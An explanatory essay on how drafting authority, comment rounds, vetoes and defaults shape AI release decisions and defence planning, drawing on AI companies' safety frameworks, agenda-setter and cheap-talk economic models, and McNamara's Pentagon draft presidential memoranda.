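# Who Drafts and Who Decides High-Stakes Safety Policy in AI Companies and Governments

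## What it means to draft, review and decide a safety policy

Companies that build the most capable AI models have to judge several times a year whether a new model is safe enough to release. Governments have begun to make similar judgements about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers possible harms from AI that start at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

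Several people share the work of making such a judgement. Some run tests, others write up what the tests mean, others object or advise, and someone with the authority to decide says yes or no. Defence ministries argued about how to divide these jobs long before language models existed, chiefly over whether military officers or civilian analysts should write the papers ministers use to make decisions.

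### An imagined release

Suppose a fictional developer, Tarn, plans to release a model called Tarn 5 in three weeks. Testers spend the first week trying to get the model to help them break into computer networks and grow pathogens. Its biology score is just below the level at which Tarn's own rules require stronger safeguards, and the testers aren't sure they have seen the full extent of the model's abilities. This worry is normal, and OpenAI treats any one-time test of this kind as a lower bound on what a model can do, because techniques for drawing out its abilities keep improving.

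Some results may come from outside the company. In the United States, the government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. If it tested Tarn 5 early, its findings would go to whoever receives the other results.

A small team writes the risk assessment. It has to summarise a table of scores in one sentence, and it could honestly write at least two: that the model does not reach the threshold, or that nobody can rule out that it does. The team picks the second. It sets out three options (release now, release with stricter filters on biology questions, or wait a month for more tests) and recommends the filters. The team has *drafting authority*, the recognised right to write the text, options and recommendation on which others comment and a leader decides. A product manager who emails the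 chief executive a rival memo doesn't have this authority, however good the memo, because nobody else has to work from it.

The draft then goes to product, legal and security staff for the *comment round*, in which units that did not write it may object. They have two working days. The product managers complain that the filters will annoy biologists who are paying customers. A security engineer points out that the draft hardly mentions how little time the testers had. The drafters fix the passage about time and put the complaint about biologists in an annex. A committee of senior staff reads the revised draft and recommends release with filters.

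The chief executive agrees, and Tarn only now has a decision. The *decision right* is the recognised power to make the final choice, whoever wrote the draft. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate holds this right, and decides after hearing recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. A group can also hold the decision right. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves model releases.

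Tarn's board hears the news the same day and may object. If it can only stop the launch, it has a *veto*, the power to stop an action without choosing what is done instead. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, picks the outside reviewers of its risk reports, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to get approval for them from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. The policy lets the trustees reject a reviewer but doesn't let them appoint one. OpenAI's board has more than a veto, since it may reverse a decision and also order a different course.

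Tarn's paper trail leaves out two things that affect the result. One is the *default*, which is what happens if nobody decides. If the chief executive falls ill on the eve of the launch, the default determines whether the model is released as scheduled or waits for a signature. The other is the *reporting line*, the chain of managers who set a unit's budget, tasks and careers. If the head of the drafting team reports to the head of product, the person who most wants the launch has power over the team. Anthropic's complaints procedure allows for a similar problem by letting staff who suspect a breach of its safety policy go to the officer who runs the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer.

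### The policy, the assessment and the decision

People say "safety policy" for three different objects, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Tarn's rule about the biology threshold belongs to a standing policy, written before Tarn 5 existed and meant to outlast it. Such a policy is usually called a *safety framework*. In it, a developer publishes which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. A standing policy can still change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026.

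An assessment applies the framework to one or more models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its framework. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level. Both were findings about what Astra could do, not decisions about whether to release it.

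Deciding on a policy is a separate act from drafting or reviewing it, even when the decision follows soon after. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI base their go/no-go decisions on whether they deem the risks acceptable. A company must find the risks acceptable before going ahead, but it might still hold a model back for another reason, such as the cost of running it.

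It matters to keep these objects apart because different people write and decide each of them. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the periodic Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the officer who runs the policy) approve it and decide what it means for deployment. When the policy itself changes, the same two people propose the change and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The chief executive therefore decides on the report but only proposes changes to the policy, so who is in charge of safety at such a company depends on which one is meant.

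Risk assessments and model releases can also happen at different times. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. A release below that threshold can therefore rest on an assessment finished before the model was ready.

Assessments and decisions can also lead to changes in policy. When OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework, it had not yet worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need. The framework required a halt to further development until it had, and OpenAI expected to revise the document before any model reached that level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), new models had reached that level by August 2026, while the company was still preparing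 another version, and it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training.

### Professional staff and analytic units

Suppose a defence ministry has to decide how many submarines to buy. Naval officers know how long a crew can stay at sea, how often the reactor needs work and what tends to break on a long patrol. They are *professional staff*, meaning people who do or command the work being judged and have specialist knowledge of it. They also hope to command the submarines, and they depend on the navy for promotion.

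An *analytic unit* is a staff office that answers to the decider and compares options across departments but does not run the work itself. The best-known case is the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis in the 1960s. When a defense ministry considers buying submarines, for example, a civilian office that reports to the minister asks what else the money would buy, and whether bombers or land-based missiles would do the same job for less. Neither the navy nor the air force has much reason to make that comparison fairly. The office can compare spending across the whole budget, but perhaps nobody in it has ever been to sea, and it gets many of its facts about submarines from the navy.

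In an AI company, safety researchers most closely match the officers, and a policy or risk office most closely matches the analysts. The researchers build the tests, run them and know which results to distrust. The risk office acts for the chief executive, comparing biological risks with hacking risks, the new model with what competitors already sell, and one launch date with another. Real companies use both kinds of people. At Anthropic, the specialists write the Risk Reports. At OpenAI, lawyers maintain a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The heads of the safety teams may propose changes, but the legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs.

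The comparison is loose, though, and fails in places. Part of the case for civilian analysts in a defence ministry is that elected civilians should control the armed forces. Company safety researchers are civilians too, and no similar principle justifies giving a risk office authority over them.

Experts may also do the job of an analytic unit, which is to weigh benefits against risks across a whole company. Anthropic's experts, for example, test the models and then draft a report that has to explain whether the benefits of releasing them justify the risks.

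Which employees of an AI company count as the professionals depends on what the work is, and that isn't obvious. If the work is testing for danger, the professionals are the safety researchers. If it is building and selling the model, they are the engineers who trained it, and the safety researchers look much more like a defense minister's civilian analysts, because they are outsiders to the project, lack first-hand knowledge, and are suspected of not caring whether the model ships. Evidence that civilian analysts improved or damaged military planning can't be applied to an AI company until someone specifies which employees correspond to the analysts and which to the military professionals.

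Military expertise also differs from AI safety expertise because some officers have fought wars, while nobody has a career's experience of AI catastrophes. AI companies admit that they leave much to judgement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that the company's assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model could automate AI research at a level that calls for extra safeguards, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". AI safety specialists therefore have a weaker claim to be right about their field than a submarine captain has about submarines. When tests leave more questions open, more depends on how the policy is worded, so it matters more who drafts it.

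### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Job titles and organisation charts are a poor guide to all this. Four questions get further, and they work for a ministry as well as for a company:

- Who writes the first draft?
- Who may comment, and for how long?
- Who can stop the action?
- What is the default?

At Tarn, the risk team drafts the policy, the product, legal and security staff have two days to review it, and the chief executive and the board decide. If the chief executive is ill, what happens depends on the calendar or the signature rule.

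The second question has a time limit in it because a right to comment can be worth very little. Two days is enough to correct a sentence and too short to rerun a test. The order of events counts too. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of a Risk Report to publish their comments within 30 days, but it sends them the report at about the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive has approved it. Those reviewers can embarrass the company or influence the next report. They can't change the draft on which the chief executive acted. (Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments earlier, and it hopes to finish the formal review before the board's.)

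Rules about thresholds often contain an unstated default, which is the outcome they favour if nobody argues either way. Under Google's framework, the default is launch for a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels, because such a model counts as acceptable to deploy with no further argument. Under OpenAI's, the default is delay for a model that reaches the level called "High", which stays unreleased until its safeguards are good enough.

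### Faster decisions, better judgement

Leaders who take drafting authority from one group and give it to another generally hope for faster decisions, better judgement, or both.

A leader may change who drafts a policy in the hope of speed or better judgement. A text that five departments negotiate moves only as fast as the slowest department, while a single office near the leader can produce one in days. The hope of better judgement can justify a move in either direction. A leader may assign the drafting to analysts out of distrust of the professionals' interest in their own programme, or return it to the professionals out of a belief that the analysts don't understand the work.

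Speed and good judgement conflict because good judgement takes time. Anthropic recorded a small instance in October 2024. Its policy at the time called for new tests every three months, and it finished one round three days late. The company reported that the extra days had helped its teams get more out of the model and had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The company was explaining its own missed deadline, so its account deserves some caution, but the trade-off it describes is real. Cutting the comment round has the same effect, since the objections that take longest to write may be the ones that need new evidence. A transfer can even slow the work at first, while the new drafters learn what the old ones knew.

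An organisation can sometimes give a quick answer first and a careful one later. After a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI found that it could not rule the danger out, and it announced this the next day. It did not reach a firmer conclusion until September. A weak early finding like this is useful if people act on it, and OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not show otherwise. But if a launch goes ahead unless somebody proves the danger, the same finding would not stop it, and the careful answer might come after the release.

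## How the drafter shapes the decision

A drafter can have a lot of power over a decision that someone else makes. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of where that power comes from. In some, the decider has clear preferences but is offered only one proposal. In others, the decider doesn't know which option to prefer and has to rely on someone who does.

### One proposal and a default

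The possible safeguards for Tarn's models can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100. The chief executive wants 50. The current rule is at 20, and the head of safety, who drafts the new rule, wants 90. The chief executive can sign the draft or refuse it, and a refusal leaves the current rule in place. Because a rule 30 points too strict is as bad to the chief executive as one 30 points too lax, the chief executive finds any draft from 20 to 80 at least as good as the current rule. The head of safety therefore drafts a rule at 80, the strictest the chief executive will accept, and the chief executive signs it.

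If the chief executive could amend the draft freely, they would change the 80 to 50. The drafter's gain also depends on the rule already in force. Had that rule been 45, the head of safety could have gotten at most 55, because the chief executive would have refused anything higher.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled how the drafter of a proposal influences local referendums. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget. Voters accept or reject it, and if they reject it, the district spends a fallback amount fixed by a legal rule. The setter wants as much spending as possible, though not necessarily for selfish reasons. In their example, the setter is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town. They proved that when the fallback is below what the median voter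 wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget that passes and may increase it.

It follows that a highway department can get more money for a new bridge if the old one is in worse shape, even though under cost-benefit analysis the best size for a worthwhile new bridge doesn't depend on the old one. Voters may also be better off if officials can levy some tax without a vote, because the schools then still get some money if voters reject the budget. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the theory in Oregon, where school districts could spend up to a limit tied to their 1916 budgets without a vote. Districts with a low 1916 figure should, other things equal, now spend more.

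The same arithmetic applies to a drafter who wants lax rules. In the table, the chief executive still wants 50 and can't amend the draft, and the drafter is either the head of safety, who wants 90, or a product manager, who wants 10.

| Rule in force | Drafts the chief executive would sign | Result if the head of safety drafts | Result if the product manager drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 10 |
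| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 45 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 95 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 10 |

When the default is very far from what the decider wants, in either direction, whoever drafts the proposal can get everything they want. A company that holds every model back until someone signs may therefore get less safety from that rule than it expects. If product staff write the release plan, a chief executive who can't accept an indefinite delay will sign a plan with weak safeguards. The choice of default should take into account who will be drafting.

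The model's weak point is its assumption that the decider can't amend the draft. Voters in a referendum can't, but a chief executive can send a draft back or ask somebody else for another. The model fits best just before a deadline, or where nobody outside the drafting team could write a workable alternative. It also assumes a single vote and a drafter who knows exactly what the voters will accept. A drafter who has to guess would probably ask for a bit less than 80, since voters would reject 81 and leave the figure at 20. Romer and Rosenthal later studied uncertain turnout and repeated elections in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979).

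Committees can resist the person who sets the agenda if their members vote tactically, with later votes in mind. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that this protects them less than earlier theorists thought, because those theorists considered only one type of agenda and real committees use several.

A controlled agenda still has advantages. It always produces a decision and, as Romer and Rosenthal pointed out, seems to keep down the time and effort of deciding, whereas a group that can propose anything may keep returning to the same options without settling on one. A leader who wants speed might sometimes accept an 80 to get it.

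### Advice from a biased expert

A chief executive rarely knows that they want 50. More often, the decider wants whatever safeguards the model needs, and only an expert knows what those are. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much the expert will reveal when the expert and the decider want somewhat different things.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, works through the usual example. The right level of strictness is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the expert knows it. The decider's loss is the square of the distance between the level they choose and the right one. The expert wants a level higher than the right one by a fixed amount, the bias *b*, which both of them know. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the decider can't check it.

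Exact reports can't stay credible in this setting. If the decider believed every number, an expert with a bias of 0.05 who saw 0.40 would report 0.45. The decider would learn to subtract 0.05, the expert would add more, and so on. Vaguer reports can be credible because an expert who exaggerates has to move up a whole category, which may be higher than even the expert wants. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by leaving) the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth.

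The size of the intervals follows from what happens at a boundary. Take three neighbouring cut-offs, *x*, *y* and *z*. On hearing "between *x* and *y*", the decider picks the midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2. On hearing "between *y* and *z*", the decider picks (*y* + *z*)/2. An expert who sees exactly *y* would like *y* + *b*, and must find the two choices equally good, since otherwise experts close to the boundary would switch categories. So *y* + *b* lies halfway between the two midpoints:

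*y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4, which rearranges to *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so the expert's reports get vaguer towards the end of the scale that the expert favours. With *N* intervals, the amounts by which the others exceed the shortest add up to 2*bN*(*N* − 1). That total must be less than 1 for the shortest interval to have any length.

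With a bias of 0.05, each interval must be 0.2 longer than the one before. These differences add up to 0.6 for three intervals, but four would need 1.2, more than the full range of 1, so the expert can send at most three distinguishable messages. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three intervals gives lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. In an interval of length *L*, the decider's average squared error is *L*²/12, and the truth falls there with probability *L*. The expected loss is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or (0.0024 + 0.0370 + 0.1517)/12, which is about 0.016. If the decider let the expert choose, every choice would be 0.05 too high and the loss would be 0.05², or 0.0025, less than a sixth as much.

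Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a decider should delegate the decision to a better-informed agent unless the conflict of interest between them is large relative to the decider's own uncertainty. When the conflict is small, the slight bias in the agent's choice does less harm than the decider's lack of information would.

At a bias of 0.3, the decider should instead keep the decision. Even two intervals would now need 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no message is credible. The decider picks 0.5 and expects to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. If the expert chose, the decider would lose 0.3², or 0.09. Letting the expert choose is better only when the bias is below about 0.29, the square root of 1/12.

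A decider can also let the expert pick any level up to a ceiling. Wolitzky gives the best ceiling for this example as 1 − *b*, here 0.7. When the right level is below 0.4, the expert overshoots by 0.3 as before, which adds 0.4 × 0.09, or 0.036, to the average squared error. When it is above 0.4, the expert chooses 0.7, which adds 0.018. The total of 0.054 is clearly better than the 0.083 and 0.09 from the two extremes. A company could do something similar by letting its safety team impose any safeguard up to a fixed level of severity.

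Dessein found that a decider who keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates without it, unless the conflict of interest with the expert is extreme. An expert who fears a veto has reason to write what will pass instead of what the evidence supports. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this finding. In its model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the expert drop bad proposals they would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are likely enough. This argument seems strong for AI releases, since much of the value of a board's veto is that it deters people from proposing reckless plans.

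The example also uses a continuous scale, while many release decisions are closer to yes or no. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explains why this difference matters. On a continuous scale, any disagreement makes the decider want to adjust the expert's suggestion slightly. With only a few options, a small disagreement may not be enough to justify switching to a different one, so the decider follows the advice and the expert has in effect decided. The paper also shows how advice can fail completely. If the decider ignores recommendations, the expert has no reason to do the research behind them, and then the decider is right to ignore them. This can't happen when the expert holds the decision right.

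### The decider who signs

Often the decider could learn what the expert knows but doesn't have the time. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a leader and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which projects are good. A leader who finds out picks the project they prefer. If only the subordinate finds out, the leader approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because their preferences partly overlap and choosing without information might be far worse. The subordinate then has real authority, though the leader keeps formal authority.

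Overload and urgency both produce this result. Aghion and Tirole suppose that a product will be obsolete by a certain date and that the leader loses revenue while checking the proposal. The shorter the product's life, the less checking is worth doing, and a leader who trusts the subordinate enough won't check at all. An AI model that competitors may overtake within months is such a product. Aghion and Tirole give a similar example of outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they get involved only when the finished document arrives. The two-day comment round at Tarn is rather close to that.

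A leader might respond by reserving the right to overrule the subordinate, but this gives the subordinate less reason to do research. If the leader finds out the facts independently with probability *E*, the subordinate's proposal counts only in the remaining 1 − *E* of cases, and the reward for research shrinks in proportion.

Some invented numbers illustrate how large this loss can be. Suppose the leader gains 1 from their own favourite project, 0.8 on average from the subordinate's, and nothing if neither learns the facts. If the leader's chance of learning the facts is *E*, the subordinate's is 1 − *E*. A leader who never investigates gets 0.8. A leader who learns the facts 40 per cent of the time gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.69, even before counting the effort of investigating. With these numbers, investigating benefits the leader only if they learn the facts more than three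 quarters of the time, so half-hearted supervision is worse than either thorough supervision or none.

A leader who gives up the right to decide restores the subordinate's motive for research, because the subordinate no longer has to fear being overruled by an informed leader. A leader who deals with many subordinates over the years can get part of this benefit by earning a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. Subordinates whose aims differ a lot from the leader's will withhold information that would help the leader investigate, while those who trust the leader may share more of it when the leader keeps the right to decide.

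Aghion and Tirole state some of the argument's limits. It applies to the search for good options. Where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement, more checking makes people behave better. The rule is similarly clear when testers must run a required set of tests, so a chief executive can probably check closely that they ran them all without discouraging anyone from finding out what a model can do.

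Delegation can even make subordinates lazier. This happens when they have an option that suits them, harms the leader and takes no research to find. For a product team, that option could be launching on the planned date without further tests. The leader can prevent this by ruling the option out beforehand or keeping a veto over it. The thresholds in a safety framework do something like this, since they forbid certain releases before anyone has drafted a plan.

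### Biases nobody has measured

In these models, people know, or have a fair idea of, what the others want. Tarn's chief executive may believe that the head of safety leans towards caution but cannot measure how far. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) instead considers a decider who knows only an upper limit on the expert's bias and doesn't know how likely different situations are. A rule designed for the largest possible bias also protects this decider against every smaller one.

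The decider still has to know which way the expert leans, which isn't always clear in an AI company. A safety researcher may have a reason to want the launch, such as owning shares in the company, or a reason to want a delay, such as fear for their professional reputation.

The models of advice also assume that the expert knows the answer or can find it, but Tarn's testers can't be sure of doing either. The case for delegation weakens when the expert is guessing too, because the expert's bias does as much harm as before while the decider gains less knowledge.

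The single scale is the other big simplification, because a release plan covers filters, the launch date, who gets access and how much more testing to do. Extra dimensions can help the decider. Wolitzky describes a 2002 result by the economist Marco Battaglini about two experts whose biases point in different directions. Suppose one wants stricter filters and has no stake in the date, while the other wants an early date and has no stake in the filters. The decider can learn the whole truth by asking each expert about the matter in which that expert has no stake.

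This depends on both experts knowing everything, which is unlikely when one runs the tests and the other talks to customers. Wolitzky also reports later work by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi in which the experts are no longer fully honest if the range of possible plans is limited, because one may then slant a report to get what they want elsewhere in the plan. But consulting two people with different interests can still be more useful than consulting one, even if neither tells the whole truth.

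### Competing drafts

A second draft is the obvious remedy for a single drafter's power. On the earlier scale of 0 to 100, the rule in force is at 20 and the chief executive wants 50. If the head of safety submits 80, the product manager can submit 25 and win, because 25 is closer to 50. The head of safety would do better with 70, which beats 25, but the product manager can then beat 70 with 35. Each has a reason to move towards 50, so the chief executive ends up with a rule near 50 without having to write anything.

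In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that American presidents use *multiple advocacy*, in which officials who disagree argue their cases before the leader. The leader then hears the conflict instead of a compromise that the departments have already settled among themselves. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly comparable information, staff and influence, the leader took part, and there was time for a real exchange. Someone also had to look after the process by helping the weaker side and bringing in views that nobody was putting forward. George gave this job to the president's national security adviser, and thought that whoever did it should not also push a policy of their own.

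Dessein's *Why a Group Needs a Leader* gives some theoretical support for this division of labour. In Dessein's model, a committee debates, and then either a leader or the majority decides. Letting a leader decide reduces self-serving debate and often produces better decisions than a vote. Having someone other than the leader run the discussion can help further, because it guarantees the other members a chance to be heard.

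I. M. Destler, another political scientist, replied to George in the same issue of the journal with a comment on the idea's limits and drawbacks. The most obvious drawback is delay, because two serious drafts take more work than one. A leader who had moved the drafting to a single office for speed would lose that speed by asking for a second draft.

Advocacy also rewards exaggeration. When the chief executive doesn't know what they want, one side may argue for 90 and the other for 10, and a tired chief executive may split the difference although the evidence points to 80. When the chief executive already wants 50, competition pulls the drafts towards 50. A weaker case may also win because its advocate speaks better. If the advocates share a mistaken assumption, their debate leaves it unchallenged and makes the chief executive more confident in it. A leader who has already decided can also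 stage the debate for show.

Equal resources are the hardest condition to meet. In the 1960s, the Pentagon's civilian analysts could write full alternatives to the armed services' plans, in documents called draft presidential memoranda, because they had a staff and a defense secretary who wanted to read them. At an AI company, one small team may hold all the test results. A rival drafter who sees only that team's summary can reword the recommendation but can't challenge the findings behind it. To write a full alternative, the rival would need the raw results and time with the model well before the comment round begins.

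## The Pentagon's civilian analysts take over force planning, 1961 to 1969

When Robert McNamara became US defense secretary in January 1961, military officers wrote the main papers on how many missiles, ships and army divisions the country needed. Within a year, civilians in McNamara's office were writing the papers that shaped the budget. They did so until 1969, when a new secretary gave the job of writing the first draft back to the armed services.

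### Flimsy, buff and green

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are a committee of senior officers who advise the president and the defense secretary. In the 1960s its members were a chairman and the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Each service head had to give impartial advice about the country's forces while running one of the services competing for funding. A Joint Staff, which Congress limited to 400 officers, drafted the committee's papers.

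*Staff Report on Joint Chiefs of Staff Decision-Making* (Wainstein, 1970), written for a panel reviewing the Defense Department, described how the Joint Staff drafted papers. One Joint Staff officer had about 48 hours to write a first draft, called the flimsy. Officers from each service then had a day to comment, and their superiors did not check their comments. They all met on the third day, and once they had settled their differences, the text became the next draft, called the buff. The buff went around the Joint Staff and then, on the fourth or fifth day, to senior colonels in the services, who often knew little of the earlier discussion.

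A service that objected at this point filed a dissent known as a "purple". If the colonels couldn't resolve it, the paper became a "green", with the dissent and the drafter's reply attached. About four days later it reached the Chiefs' deputies, and if they couldn't agree, it went to the Chiefs. If the Chiefs couldn't agree either, they sent the defense secretary a "split" paper. The whole process normally took three weeks.

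The Joint Staff officer formally had drafting authority but lost control of the text once it turned buff, and a single purple was usually enough to defeat a point. Wainstein thought this pushed everyone towards the loosest language, the "lowest common denominator" that all the services could accept. Services also traded votes, giving way on one paper in return for help with another. When the subject was forces, they could most easily agree on more for everybody. Open splits were rare, with the Chiefs sending up 15 in 1961, out of 1,405 decisions.

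The Chiefs defended the procedure, saying that most questions were not urgent and deserved slow study. They had faster routes for urgent ones. Under one, a paper that every service had accepted took effect after five days unless a Chief asked to discuss it. Wainstein himself thought that some inertia in a military system helps to prevent rash decisions. But contentious subjects never took the faster routes, so the secretary waited longest and got the vaguest answers when the services disagreed most.

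### The first memorandum

McNamara wanted to know which mix of weapons would do a given job for the least money. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1961 to 1964, he began by asking the Chiefs what forces each would want without President Eisenhower's budget limits. They asked for the items Eisenhower had cut. On 3 August 1961 the Chiefs sent him a paper on long-range nuclear forces in which they disagreed about every programme. He urged them to reconsider, but twelve days later each Chief reported that his views had not changed.

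McNamara turned to the staff of the department's comptroller, Charles Hitch. Hitch and several of his staff, including a young economist, Alain Enthoven, had come from the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. They compared weapons by cost and by the damage each was expected to do. The Chiefs reached a joint position on 11 September, apparently by agreeing to back both the Air Force's programme and the Navy's, and sent their reasons on 21 September. McNamara circulated his own paper two days later.

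This was the first *draft presidential memorandum*, a document in which the secretary recommended forces to the president and gave his reasons. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists the services' figures next to McNamara's own. The table shows how many Minuteman and Polaris missiles each party wanted to buy in the next budget. The Air Force kept Minuteman missiles in underground silos, and the Navy carried Polaris missiles on submarines.

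| Recommendation from | Minuteman in silos | Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara | 100 | 96 |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | at most 300 | 96 |
| Army | at most 100 | 96 |
| Navy and Marine Corps | at most 100 | 160 |
| Air Force | 600 | 0 |
| Joint Chiefs together, 11 September | 300 | 128 |

The Air Force wanted the Navy to have no Polaris missiles, while the Navy wanted as few Air Force missiles as possible. The Chiefs' joint figure for Polaris was exactly halfway between the Navy's and the Army's. These numbers are hard to explain on military grounds, so it is easy to see why a secretary of defense would want someone else to calculate them.

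McNamara mainly argued that the larger forces the services wanted would cost about $10 billion more than his over five years and destroy very little more. His staff estimated what each force could destroy in 1965 after a Soviet surprise attack. Under middle-range assumptions, either force would destroy 80 per cent of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities. The services' force would destroy 19 per cent of the Soviet missiles in hardened silos, compared with 16 per cent for McNamara's.

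Other rows of the same table gave McNamara's case less support. The services' force would destroy 88 per cent of unprotected Soviet missile sites, against 45 per cent for his, and 76 per cent of support airfields, against 52 per cent. Whether this difference was "very little" depended on how much one cared about hitting Soviet forces as well as cities. McNamara's staff also calculated results for only two forces, his own and the services' separate wishes added together, and not for the Chiefs' cheaper compromise. A president who trusted the calculations but found the services' force too expensive had only one worked-out alternative, roughly like the voters in the agenda-setter model.

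The military did get to object. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, and Eugene Zuckert, its civilian secretary, sent McNamara written dissents. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, reports that they argued for keeping a credible option to strike first. McNamara did not accept their argument. But after the Chiefs told him on 11 September that they were worried about retiring older bombers, he put five wings of B-47s back into his plan for two years.

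The memorandum then informed the budget. McNamara sent President Kennedy tentative recommendations in October and held eighteen meetings with the Chiefs about that year's budget. At the last stage he asked them to sign what people in the Pentagon called the "blood statement", declaring that the budget would make US forces far stronger than any other nation's. They agreed to say only that it would further increase combat effectiveness. Kennedy asked each Chief for an opinion in January 1962, and only the Air Force had serious reservations.

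### From two memoranda to sixteen

Poole (2012), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968*, counts two of these memoranda in 1961 and sixteen by 1968. Each was twenty to forty single-spaced pages long. The analysts had started in the comptroller's office and gained rank as the series grew, and in 1965 Systems Analysis got its own assistant secretary. Enthoven took the post that July, nine years after he joined RAND (Enthoven, *Oral History Transcript*, 1968). His office drafted the memoranda on forces, while International Security Affairs, the Pentagon's foreign policy office, drafted those on regions such as Asia.

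By the mid-1960s the work followed a set schedule. McNamara's office planned to send tentative memoranda to the Chiefs and the services in June and to issue final ones by the end of September. In 1964 the services had 30 days to review McNamara's tentative decisions and propose changes. They asked for 60 days, and he gave them 75 for the following year.

The Joint Chiefs' objections often reached the president, but in McNamara's words and next to his reply. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* of late 1962 on conventional forces, he reported the Chiefs' warning that several large attacks at once might force the country to choose between using battlefield nuclear weapons and losing large areas for a time. The Army, with the Chiefs' support, wanted another infantry division, which would cost $1.8 billion over five years. McNamara turned it down,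 partly because the country had too few aircraft to move the division's equipment quickly.

The Chiefs also had a rival draft, the annual Joint Strategic Objectives Plan, which was meant to set out the forces the country needed. They tried hard to make McNamara use it. In 1962 the force tables arrived twelve days after his deadline, in the wrong format and without supporting reasons. In 1963 the Joint Staff copied his format and even his method of comparing alternatives, but the Chiefs still disagreed about missiles, army divisions and fighter aircraft. In 1964 they added war games, which made the plan enormous, and the Chiefs themselves had many reservations about the results.

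The official history for those years says the civilians may have been inclined to find fault with these plans, but also that they found faults easily. The Chiefs' failure is a warning about competing drafts, because they had plenty of officers and better access to military facts than the analysts, but no one who could settle the text when the services disagreed.

General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1964, wanted them to present a united front to McNamara, and the number of split papers fell from 40 in 1965 to seven in 1966 and six in 1967. Agreeing more often did little to help the Chiefs, because Poole found that civilians intervened more often over the same years. He describes the sidelining of the Chiefs as the main theme of the period.

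Wainstein thought McNamara had partly defeated his own purpose, because ignoring the Chiefs gave them little reason to improve their advice. Aghion and Tirole's model likewise predicts that subordinates who expect to be overruled will make less effort. But Wainstein also judged the Chiefs' organisation much better at the end of McNamara's term than at the start, partly because McNamara's harshness had driven the services together. Cynics said the services agreed more because the papers now contained less to disagree about.

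### One dispute followed to the president

The memorandum on strategic forces for the budget years 1968 to 1972 shows how the system worked once it was mature. The hardest question it addressed was whether to build Nike-X, a network of radars and interceptors meant to shoot down incoming Soviet missiles. The Chiefs wanted to start building it.

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* first stated the forces' main purpose, *assured destruction*, which meant the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise attack. It then compared two defensive programmes. The smaller would protect 25 cities and add about $10 billion in development and investment to existing plans, while the larger would protect 52 cities and add about $20 billion.

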